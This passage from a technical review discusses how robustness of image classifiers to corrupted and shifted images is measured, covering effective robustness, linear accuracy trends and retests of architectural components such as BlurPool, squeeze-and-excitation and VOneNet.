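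Their example shows why accuracy on altered images is not enough to compare robustness. One model scores 80% on clean images and 75% on altered ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on altered images, but its accuracy drops 14 points from clean to altered images, while the first model's drops five. To decide which is more robust, researchers need to know what accuracy on altered images to expect from models with 80% and 90% clean accuracy.

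Taori and colleagues obtained that expectation by fitting a line to the standard models. They first put both accuracies on a logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting baseline as

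$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\left(w \,\text{logit}(x) + b\right)$$

where $x$ is clean accuracy, $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of logit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its accuracy on the altered images minus this baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose the slope is 0.76 and the intercept is −1.49. For a network with 76% clean accuracy, the logit is 1.153, and $0.76 \times 1.153 - 1.49 = -0.614$, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 35.1% on the altered images. For a network with 80% clean accuracy, the same steps give 39.3%. If the second network scores 42% on the altered images, its effective robustness is 2.7 points.

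Relative robustness is a simpler measure, for a model $f'$ that someone made by changing a model $f$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

If the network with 42% accuracy on corrupted images was derived from one with 76% clean accuracy and 35.1% accuracy on corrupted images, its relative robustness is 6.9 points. Its higher clean accuracy predicts 4.2 of those points, and the other 2.7 are effective robustness.

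Effective robustness and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-50s on short runs of almost identical video frames, counting a run as wrong if the model misclassified any frame. On one such dataset, effective robustness averaged 4.3 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5. The models got more runs right than their low clean accuracy predicted, but fewer than an ordinary ResNet-50.

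### Architecture and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues were mainly interested in natural shifts, which they tested with new photographs and video frames. On ImageNet-V2, clean accuracy predicted the standard models' scores almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for) of 1.00 after rounding. $R^2$ was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames.

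They concluded that changing the architecture does not make a model substantially more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest. The models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, so the conclusion covers eight years of convolutional networks but not vision transformers.

Most of the exceptions were trained on more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNet-V2, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.2, so extra data did not always help.

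Robustness to natural shifts is a poor predictor of robustness to corruption. Among the models outside the standard group, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation was close to zero for ObjectNet but higher for the two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix was almost 17 points more accurate on corrupted images than a plain ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was −0.1.

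The finding about architecture may therefore not hold for corruption either. A table in Taori and colleagues' appendix lists every model's clean accuracy beside its average accuracy on 20 kinds of corruption, most of them in two versions. It groups some of the standard models by clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
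| VGG-13 | 69.9% | 28.5% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 35.0% | +0.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 38.8% | +1.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 46.1% | 0.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 49.4% | +0.1 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 49.8% | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.2% | 53.3% | −0.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 80.3% | 56.9% | +0.3 |

VGG-13 and GoogLeNet are equally accurate on clean images and differ by little more than a point on ImageNet-V2, but they are ten points apart on corrupted images. Among the more accurate networks, the spread on corrupted images is smaller, about four points. Clean accuracy leaves much larger differences unexplained on corrupted images than on new photographs. The networks are released checkpoints from several developers, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps, and architecture could account for some of the rest.

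### Correcting the gap between DeiT and ResNet

The same calculation is better controlled with Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, because all five networks share the DeiT recipe. The three ResNets can serve as the baseline. A straight line through their clean accuracies and reported mCEs (most likely plain error rates) has a slope of about −2.4, so each extra point of clean accuracy goes with about 2.4 fewer points of error on corrupted images.

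At DeiT-S's clean accuracy of 79.9%, this line gives an error of 46.2, and at DeiT-B's 81.8% it gives 41.7. The two transformers' actual errors were 42.8 and 38.0, which are 3.4 and 3.7 points lower than predicted.

The gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{50.3 - 42.8}_{7.5} = \underbrace{(50.3 - 46.2)}_{4.1 \text{ from clean accuracy}} + \underbrace{(46.2 - 42.8)}_{3.4 \text{ remaining}}$$

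This is only an illustration, since three ResNets are very few for a baseline, but the result does not depend much on how the line is fitted. Fitting on the logit scale changes the predictions by about 0.1 points or less, and using only two of the three ResNets leaves DeiT-S with a gap of 3.2 to 3.8 points. A line through the two transformers, extended down to ResNet-50's clean accuracy, gives a similar gap of 3.0 points.

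Random variation is also too small to explain the remainder. If every network's error had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across seeds, the standard deviation of the remainder for DeiT-S would be about 0.7 points.

Two simpler corrections give a different result. One measures the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, which is also the idea behind relative mCE. The other measures retention, the share of clean accuracy that remains under corruption.

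| Network, 300 epochs | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop | Retention | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 49.7% | 28.4 | 63.6% | +0.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 54.2% | 26.0 | 67.6% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 59.2% | 22.9 | 72.1% | +0.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 57.2% | 22.7 | 71.6% | +3.4 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 62.0% | 19.8 | 75.8% | +3.7 |

ResNet-200 retains a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy on corrupted images than DeiT-S, and the two models' drops in accuracy are almost equal. Retention and drop both improve steadily from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200, so neither measure removes the influence of clean accuracy. Comparing drops assumes that each additional point of clean accuracy comes with one additional point of corrupted accuracy, but among these ResNets it comes with 2.4. Comparing retention assumes that corrupted accuracy rises in proportion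 to clean accuracy, which also underestimates the increase. Effective robustness instead estimates the relationship from the data, but this requires the data to follow a line.

### Which shifts follow a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. It used the probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution and behaves much like the logit scale.

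For models trained on CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was above 0.99 on four other collections of ordinary photographs. It was 0.996 for ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On tissue samples from a new hospital, however, the accuracy of models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Eight of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C had a clear linear trend: fog, brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic distortion, spatter and saturation. Among the fits that Miller and colleagues list, fog had the highest $R^2$, at 0.990, and brightness had 0.940. Several other corruptions had no linear trend. Gaussian noise had one of the worst fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. The correction is therefore reasonable for fog but weak for noise, where two networks with the same clean accuracy can score very differently.

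For each corruption, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Miller and colleagues had no explanation for this difference. The closer fit is encouraging for corrections on ImageNet, but clean accuracy still predicts corrupted accuracy well for some corruptions and badly for others, and a model's average over all 15 mixes the two.

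For fog, Miller and colleagues also varied the depth, learning rate, momentum and weight decay of a ResNet, along with the amount of training data and the number of epochs. The resulting networks all stayed close to the line, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The experiment did not vary augmentation, the part of the recipe that matters most for corruption, so it doesn't show whether augmentation moves networks off the line. Weight decay seemed to do so in one case, when they fine-tuned ImageNet models to recognize animals in photographs from wildlife cameras.

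Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, looked for models that break the trend. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and pruned them, which means removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, with three families of pruning methods. They then fitted a separate line for each architecture and averaged the $R^2$ values, giving one average for each family of methods:

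- brightness: 0.89 to 0.97
- contrast: 0.66 to 0.91
- defocus blur: 0.39 to 0.63
- pixelation: 0.33 to 0.61
- Gaussian noise: 0.10 to 0.47

The fit gets worse as the corruption affects finer detail. For Gaussian noise, one family of methods had a negative average slope, so the pruned networks that did better on clean images tended to do worse on noisy ones.

These values are lower than Miller and colleagues' for defocus blur, where they found a clear trend. The difference may arise because Miller and colleagues included both very weak and very strong classifiers. A trend that is obvious across such a range can disappear among versions of one network with similar accuracy, so a high $R^2$ across hundreds of models does not guarantee a reliable correction for two networks whose accuracies differ by two points.

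### Why accuracies might follow a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. It has two classes, labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The features of an image are a list of $d$ numbers, scattered around the point $y\mu$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy

$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}\right)$$

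where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift then changes the data in three ways. It multiplies the distance between the classes by $\alpha$, moves the class centers by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the baseline function.) Putting the new values into the same formula and undoing $\Phi$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta\,\theta^\top \Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

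The first term is a line with the same slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier. The second term varies by classifier, but it is close to zero when $d$ is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. With a slope of 0.7, for instance, every classifier with 90% clean accuracy should score about 81.5% on the shifted data.

The argument holds only if $\Delta$ is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data may give a model information about the shift and lift it above the line. By the same reasoning, augmentation that resembles the test corruptions may also lift a model above the line.

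It also needs the shift to leave the pattern of variation unchanged. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ describes this variation and the shift adds equal noise of variance $s^2$ in all directions, accuracy becomes

$$\text{acc}' = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta + s^2\|\theta\|^2}}\right)$$

Clean accuracy depends on $\theta^\top\mu$ and $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$, so two classifiers can have the same clean accuracy but different $\|\theta\|$. The one with larger weights loses more accuracy to the noise. In this setting, a penalty on large weights makes a classifier more robust than its clean accuracy predicts.

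To test the idea, Miller and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian noise with noise that varies in the same way as CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The model is far simpler than a deep network, but this result suggests it captures one real cause of the poor fit. The result is also consistent with the frequency explanation for why some recipes work, since a network that relies less on fine detail can gain robustness to noise without gaining clean accuracy.

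### The choice of baseline models

Even when the line fits well, effective robustness depends on which models researchers use to fit it. Taori and colleagues meant their standard group to exclude robustness interventions, but training recipes are hard to classify this way. They counted Mixup and CutMix as interventions, but EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment as standard models.

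The choice of augmentation policy can affect accuracy on corrupted images. EfficientNet-B7 scored 62.8% on them with AutoAugment and 69.1% with RandAugment, while its clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.3% and 84.7%. Both versions are in the standard group. For the smaller EfficientNet-B5, the two recipes were only about a point apart.

If the most accurate models in a baseline were also trained with the strongest augmentation, the fitted line is steeper because it includes the effect of augmentation. A new architecture trained with a modern recipe may then appear only about as robust as its clean accuracy predicts. An equally accurate network trained without the augmentation will appear less robust than predicted, even if the two architectures are equally robust under the same recipe.

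Even when all networks share one recipe, the line still depends on which architectures are chosen. Wang and colleagues trained convolutional networks with DeiT-S's recipe and reached roughly the same clean accuracy. DeiT-S's corruption error was 4.9 to 7.3 points lower than that of their four unmodified networks, but 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than that of the four final versions.

DeiT-S is thus either much more robust than expected from its clean accuracy or slightly less robust, depending on which convolutional networks it is compared with. The remaining 3.4 points in the calculation above are an advantage over ordinary ResNets specifically, and a different set of convolutional networks would give a different number.

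### Recipes that move models off the line

The table, again from Taori and colleagues' appendix, shows that training recipes affect corrupted accuracy in ways that don't depend on clean accuracy. Correcting for clean accuracy therefore removes some, but not all, of the recipe's effect.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 76.1% | 41.6% |
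| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 44.7% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-101, plain | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-152, plain | 78.3% | 47.8% |

A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix has almost the same clean accuracy as a plain ResNet-101 but is 4.7 points more accurate on corrupted images. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix has slightly higher clean accuracy than a plain ResNet-152 but is 3.1 points less accurate on corrupted images. If these had been unfamiliar architectures, a researcher correcting only for clean accuracy might have called the first design robust and the second fragile, even though the training recipe accounts for much of the difference.

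The correction also does not remove the advantage a model gains from training on corruptions that are in the test. Taori and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 directly on Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression, all of which were in their test. Compared with their plain ResNet-50, its accuracy was 3.4 points lower on clean images and 9.7 points higher on corrupted ones. Its effective robustness would therefore be very high.

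Bai and colleagues' results show the size of the problem for the comparison between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. In their 100-epoch runs with a cosine schedule, adding RandAugment and Mixup lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.7 points and its error on corrupted images by 4.6. At 2.4 points of error for each point of clean accuracy, the lower clean accuracy alone would have raised the error by about 4.0. The recipe change is therefore worth about 8.6 points of effective robustness, more than twice the 3.4 points that DeiT-S had left after the correction. (The slope comes from the 300-epoch runs, so this is a rough figure.)

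Correcting for clean accuracy with the same slope does not remove the effect of unmatched recipes. The default ResNet-50's error was 15.1 points higher than that of the 300-epoch DeiT-S. Its lower clean accuracy (76.9% against 79.9%) accounts for about 7.1 of those points, leaving 8.0. With matched recipes, the remainder was 3.4, so more than half of DeiT-S's apparent advantage after correction was due to the recipe.

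Recipes can also change how much effective robustness differs between architectures. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that, when trained without augmentation, two older convolutional designs with no shortcut connections had higher effective robustness than ResNet-18 on several corruptions that affect medium or fine detail. With augmentation, the differences between the three architectures shrank. An architecture's measured advantage can therefore depend on the recipe even after correcting for clean accuracy.

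### Models with different training data

It is also unclear which images count as the clean test when models are trained on different datasets. Shi and colleagues studied CLIP models trained on captioned images from two large web collections, YFCC and LAION. These models can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by matching the photographs with class names.

They first compared YFCC models with ordinary ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the clean test was made from YFCC images. Each group scored relatively badly on clean images from the other group's training data. This lowered its expected performance on ImageNet-V2, so it appeared to do better than expected.

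Shi and colleagues therefore used both clean tests at once, which turns the line into a plane:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\left(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two clean test sets. Across four natural shifts, the average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points with the line to 0.0 with the plane. The plane also fitted much better, with $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98.

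A single clean test may therefore not be enough to compare heavily pretrained transformers with ResNets trained on ImageNet alone. But the new method only works when researchers know what data the models were trained on, so it can't easily be applied to models trained on JFT-300M, which is internal to Google. It also assumes that training does not alter the data much beyond basic augmentation, which may not hold for recipes built on AugMix or stylized images. Shi and colleagues tested natural shifts, not corruptions, and they do not propose replacing the line with the plane for models trained on the same data.

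In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) acknowledged these results but kept ImageNet as the only clean test because they were interested in shifts away from ImageNet in particular. Retention and effective robustness led them to similar conclusions. CLIP models trained on large web collections were the most robust, but became less robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Models trained only on ImageNet had no effective robustness, and neither did CLIP models trained on a captioned version of ImageNet.

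They found this pattern in both ResNets and vision transformers. A ResNet-50 could have high effective robustness or none, depending on its training data, so a high value is evidence about the architecture only if the compared models were trained on the same data.

### Clean accuracy as part of an architecture's effect

Even when networks share a training recipe and data, correcting for clean accuracy removes part of the architecture's effect on corrupted accuracy, and better measurement can't solve this problem. Unlike an ordinary confound, clean accuracy is partly a result of the architecture. A better design may help a network recognize objects in all kinds of images, which raises both its clean and its corrupted accuracy. Statisticians call a variable like clean accuracy a mediator, because part of the cause's effect passes through it.

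In Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200 lowered the error on corrupted images by 9.5 points. The recipe was the same, so the improvement must have come from the larger architecture. Effective robustness misses this gain because ResNets of different depths define the line, so both networks score about zero.

Under the DeiT recipe, the total effect of choosing DeiT-S over ResNet-50 is 7.5 points. The 3.4 points that remain after the correction estimate the direct effect, the part that does not pass through clean accuracy. The other 4.1 points also result from choosing DeiT-S, so subtracting them as if they had another cause would be wrong.

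A developer choosing between the two networks needs the total effect, while the direct effect is more relevant to the claim that a transformer resists corruption beyond what its higher accuracy on clean images explains.

Even the direct effect is uncertain, because equal gains in clean accuracy do not always bring equal gains in corrupted accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' results, replacing a plain ResNet-50 with a plain ResNet-152 raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and corrupted accuracy by 6.2. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points but corrupted accuracy by only 3.1. The estimate of 4.1 points assumes that DeiT-S's extra clean accuracy raises corrupted accuracy as much as an equal gain from a deeper ResNet would. If it raises corrupted accuracy less, the direct effect accounts for more of the 7.5-point gap.

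## Component claims that shrank, reversed or held up on retesting

Papers often credit a gain to one added component, such as a blur filter or an attention layer. Later work can test the claim by training a network with and without that component. If the conditions match the original ones and the gain is missing, the result has failed to replicate. If the gain appears under one recipe but not another, the component's effect depends on the recipe. A gain may also shrink because the original figure was the best of many runs, or because the recipe changed along with the component and the figure reflected both changes.

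### Squeeze-and-excitation, ResNeXt and ResNet-D on clean images

The most systematic retests cover only clean accuracy. Wightman and colleagues trained three variants of ResNet-50 with their A1, A2 and A3 recipes. SE-ResNet-50 adds squeeze-and-excitation, which reweights channels. ResNeXt-50 splits its 3×3 convolutions into parallel groups. ResNet-50-D slightly changes how the network downsamples its features and replaces the large first convolution with three small ones. The table shows each variant's accuracy lead over plain ResNet-50 in percentage points.

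| Variant | As originally reported | A1, 600 epochs | A2, 300 epochs | A3, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-ResNet-50 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | +3.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Every lead shrank, but the first column mixes training recipes. The figures for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 come from TorchVision, while the other two come from the papers that introduced those variants. ResNet-50-D's large lead rests on a figure of 79.3%, which *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2020) attributes to a collection of tricks that includes changes to preprocessing, learning-rate decay and initialization.

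Lee and colleagues also tested two of these components with matched training. ResNet-D raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points, from 76.87% to 77.37%, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 points gained under the three newer recipes. Its benefit therefore held up, but the other 2.7 points or so of its apparent lead came from better training.

Squeeze-and-excitation is less consistent, gaining 1.1 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment but losing 1.1 under A3. All three recipes suit plain ResNet-50, so one tuned for SE-ResNet-50 might restore its lead. The results show that its benefit depends on the recipe, but they don't show that the original claim was wrong.

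Chance also matters for differences this small. Across ten seeds, ResNet-50 under A1 averaged 80.24% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, and the run used in the comparison scored 80.38%. Measured against the average, SE-ResNet-50's deficit falls from 0.4 to about 0.2 points, which is less than two standard deviations. On ImageNet-V2, SE-ResNet-50 leads by 0.1 points. Its deficit under A3 is much less likely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation there is only 0.09 points.

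### Seeds, laboratories and selective reporting

With 100 seeds of the A2 recipe, Wightman and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.10 points on the ImageNet validation set and 0.23 on ImageNet-V2. Test-set size can explain the difference, because ImageNet-V2 has a fifth as many images. If seeds changed the answers on individual images independently, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, from 0.10 to 0.22. The seed that scored best on ImageNet-V2 was only average on the validation set, so a high score on one test set can be luck.

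Accuracy on corrupted images appears to vary more between training seeds than clean accuracy does. *Suppress and Diversify* reports eight seeds of a ResNet-18 trained with its proposed method. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, while ImageNet-C accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Without one unusually good seed, the ImageNet-C standard deviation falls to 0.5 points, which is still larger than for clean accuracy.

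Networks trained with the same recipe evidently differ in how well they handle corruption, even when they are almost equally accurate on clean images. A small test set cannot explain these differences, since ImageNet-C contains 75 versions of the validation set. The method's random changes to the network's filters may add to the spread, but Wang and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.6 points for ordinary training.

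One point of average accuracy on ImageNet-C corresponds to about 1.3 points of AlexNet-normalized mCE. If the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.0 points, the difference in mCE between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 to 1.8 points. A component that lowers mCE by one or two points in a single pair of runs may therefore have no effect.

Results also vary between laboratories. With the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe, ResNet-50's error on corrupted images was 50.3 for Bai and colleagues and 51.2 for Wang and colleagues. Random seeds could produce a difference of 0.9. The second network had the higher error despite its slightly higher clean accuracy (78.4% versus 78.1%).

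Some differences between laboratories are too large for seeds to explain. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 10 to 12 points in the earlier experiments, but by only 3.9 in *Suppress and Diversify*, from 76.7 to 72.8. That run lasted 90 epochs instead of 180 and used standard PyTorch modules, which include AugMix's image augmentations but not its consistency loss. If the researchers did not add the loss themselves, they tested only the augmentation part of the method. The result is better described as an incomplete reproduction than a failed one. Yang and colleagues, from the same group, report 71.7 for AugMix under a similar recipe, so even one laboratory's figures can differ by about a point.

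Mixup held up well. It lowered mCE by 5.0 points in *Suppress and Diversify*, close to the 5.7-point reduction that Chun and colleagues found and the 4.9 points that Atienza found.

Selective reporting is harder to detect because readers rarely see the runs that authors left out. Wightman and colleagues show how easily it could happen. The best of their 100 A2 seeds scored 79.98%, about 0.26 points above the average, a gap more than half the size of ResNet-D's lead under the same recipe. One A1 network reached 80.54% when they kept the central 90% of each test image, but they advise against reporting that figure because they consider it overfitted. They had also chosen to keep 95% instead of the usual 87.5% after looking at one seed. Over ten seeds, the two settings averaged 80.24% and 80.18%, too close to tell which is better.

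Differences in training are enough to explain why most of the ResNet variants' gains shrank on retesting. A smaller gain in a retest is not by itself evidence of selective reporting.

### ResNeXt, squeeze-and-excitation and ConvNeXt on corrupted images

Wightman and colleagues did not measure corruption error, and no study appears to have repeated their full comparison on ImageNet-C. But *Suppress and Diversify* includes plain ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 networks trained with two recipes, which allows a retest of ResNeXt.

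The basic recipe lasts 90 epochs and uses only cropping, flipping and color changes. The stronger recipe lasts 600 epochs and adds Mixup, CutMix, random erasing, label smoothing, repeated augmentation and TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation to each image. It also averages the network's weights over training. ImageNetV2-C applies the 15 standard corruptions to ImageNet-V2. All rows except the first show AlexNet-normalized mCE.

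| Test | Basic: ResNet-50 | Basic: ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt's lead | Stronger: ResNet-50 | Stronger: ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.7% | 77.4% | 1.7 | 80.7% | 81.1% | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 72.3 | 4.4 | 66.5 | 62.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 79.4 | 74.6 | 4.8 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 73.2 | 69.8 | 3.4 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 2.5 |
| ImageNetV2-C | 83.1 | 79.6 | 3.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 2.4 |

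ResNeXt-50 lost three-quarters of its lead on clean images but kept almost nine-tenths of its lead on ImageNet-C and at least two-thirds on each of the other three sets. The remaining gain of 3.9 points on ImageNet-C is about two to four times the standard deviation expected across seeds. A component can therefore look obsolete on clean images and still improve robustness, so the shrinkage in Wightman and colleagues' table may not carry over to corrupted images.

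The evidence on whether squeeze-and-excitation helps with corrupted images is contradictory. Zhou and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.2 points, but their figure for the plain network may be too low. The gain would be only 0.4 or 1.3 points when measured against the plain ResNet-50s that Bai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained with the DeiT recipe.

The stronger recipe also provides a retest of the 23.5-point gap that Liu and colleagues reported between ConvNeXt-T and a conventionally trained ResNet-50. In *Suppress and Diversify*, ConvNeXt-T scored 60.9 and ResNet-50 scored 66.5 under the stronger recipe, so the gap was only 5.6 points. The original gap then splits into three parts:

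$$\underbrace{76.7 - 66.5}_{10.2} + \underbrace{66.5 - 60.9}_{5.6} + \underbrace{60.9 - 53.2}_{7.7} = 23.5$$

The first part is ResNet-50's gain from better training, the second is the difference between the architectures under the shared recipe, and the last is the difference between two versions of ConvNeXt-T. Liu and colleagues' version was more robust, although its clean accuracy was slightly lower (82.1% compared with 82.5%). Their recipe probably explains most of the 7.7-point difference, since random seeds would produce far less variation, but differences between laboratories may contribute. These results don't show how much ResNet-50 would gain from Liu and colleagues' recipe, so 5.6 points is the architecture's effect under one recipe, not a general estimate.

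### BlurPool

BlurPool is a change to the way a network shrinks its features. Max-pooling takes the largest value in each small window and then discards some of the results. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed that this makes the output depend heavily on the exact position of the input. For the signal

$$[0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1]$$

max-pooling over pairs gives $[0,1,0,1]$. If the signal moves by one position, the output becomes $[1,1,1,1]$. The cause is aliasing, in which sampling a signal too sparsely distorts its fine detail.

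BlurPool separates the two steps. It takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and only then discards values. In the same example, the two outputs become $[0.5,1,0.5,1]$ and $[0.75,0.75,0.75,0.75]$, which are much closer. Networks can use the same blur in convolutions that skip positions.

Zhang tested three filters of increasing strength on ResNet-50. They raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points and lowered mCE from 76.4 to 75.2, 73.7 and 73.4. The gains were larger for noise and pixelation, as expected from a method that removes fine detail, but blurred images also improved. The baseline was an already trained network, while Zhang trained the modified ones with PyTorch's standard schedules, so the training recipes were probably close but not identical.

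Other groups confirmed the gain on clean images. Lee and colleagues found an improvement of 0.5 points. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports 76.49% accuracy for its baseline ResNet-50. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020), which shares much of the 2021 paper's text and probably its experiments, reports 77.14% or 77.15% after adding blur around the shortcut connections that shrink the features.

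These experiments also tested whether a blur filter might help by letting each position draw on a larger part of the image, even without reducing aliasing. Accuracy fell when trainable filters enlarged that area instead. The placement of the blur also affected accuracy, which fell to as little as 61.00% with blurring around every convolution. It also fell with blurring around the first convolution, probably because that layer's large filters can already learn to smooth the image.

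Anti-aliasing helps less when a network already has other improvements. Lee and colleagues added it to a ResNet-50 that already had ResNet-D and two further architectural changes. They gained only 0.12 points, and speed fell from 359 to 312 images per second. ResNet-D's average pooling already smooths some of the features, so the effects of the two components may overlap.

Mixup, a simple change to the training recipe, improves robustness to corrupted images more than BlurPool does. Ngnawé and colleagues list their plain ResNet-50 at 76.9 and their ResNet-50 with Mixup at 68.1 (lower is better), a gain of 8.8 points. They list BlurPool at 73.4 but credit that figure to Zhang, so it is not a retest. Against Zhang's own baseline of 76.4, which is the fair comparison, BlurPool gains 3.0 points. Their table does not include a network with both, so it does not show whether BlurPool still helps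 when Mixup is used.

BlurPool's robustness gain is also roughly what its gain in clean accuracy would predict. The strongest filter lowered the average error on ImageNet-C by 2.5 points. Among the ResNets in earlier comparisons, each extra point of clean accuracy came with about 2.4 to 3.5 fewer points of ImageNet-C error. BlurPool's clean accuracy gain of 0.7 to 0.9 points would therefore predict a reduction of 1.7 to 3.2 points. The improvement is useful, but it is not evidence of more robustness than an equally accurate ResNet would have.

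### VOneNet and Gabor layers

VOneNet places a model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, in front of an ordinary convolutional network. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), the front end works in three steps:

1. A fixed bank of Gabor filters responds to stripes of particular orientations and widths. The designers drew these settings from measurements of real neurons instead of learning them from images.
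2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells, two types of neuron that respond differently to the filters' output.
3. The front end adds random variation to its output, similar to the variability of real neurons.

The original claim also covered adversarial attacks. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes a remarkable improvement against them. It also notes that removing the filters for fine stripes weakens that protection but makes the network more robust to blur. An average over ImageNet-C can hide such trade-offs. Later researchers extended VOneNet into an ensemble whose front ends each target a particular type of attack or corruption.

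*Suppress and Diversify* reran VOneNet and Gabor layers on ImageNet-C. Gabor layers, which replace a network's first layers with Gabor filters, were proposed mainly as a defence against adversarial attacks.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | – |
| VOneNet | 40.3% | +1.1 |
| Gabor layers | 37.5% | −1.7 |

The paper describes both results as strict reproductions. Yang and colleagues report the same figures, but the two papers come from one group, so they count as one retest. The difference of 1.1 points could be due to the choice of seed, although Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that VOneNet brings substantial robustness gains. The loss from Gabor layers is larger but is also based on a single reported figure.

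Neither paper reports the clean accuracy of these two networks. If VOneNet's fixed front end reduced its clean accuracy, it could have gained considerable effective robustness while barely improving on ImageNet-C. If its clean accuracy stayed the same, its robustness gain was small. Gabor layers may also have lowered accuracy on corrupted images only because they lowered it on clean ones.

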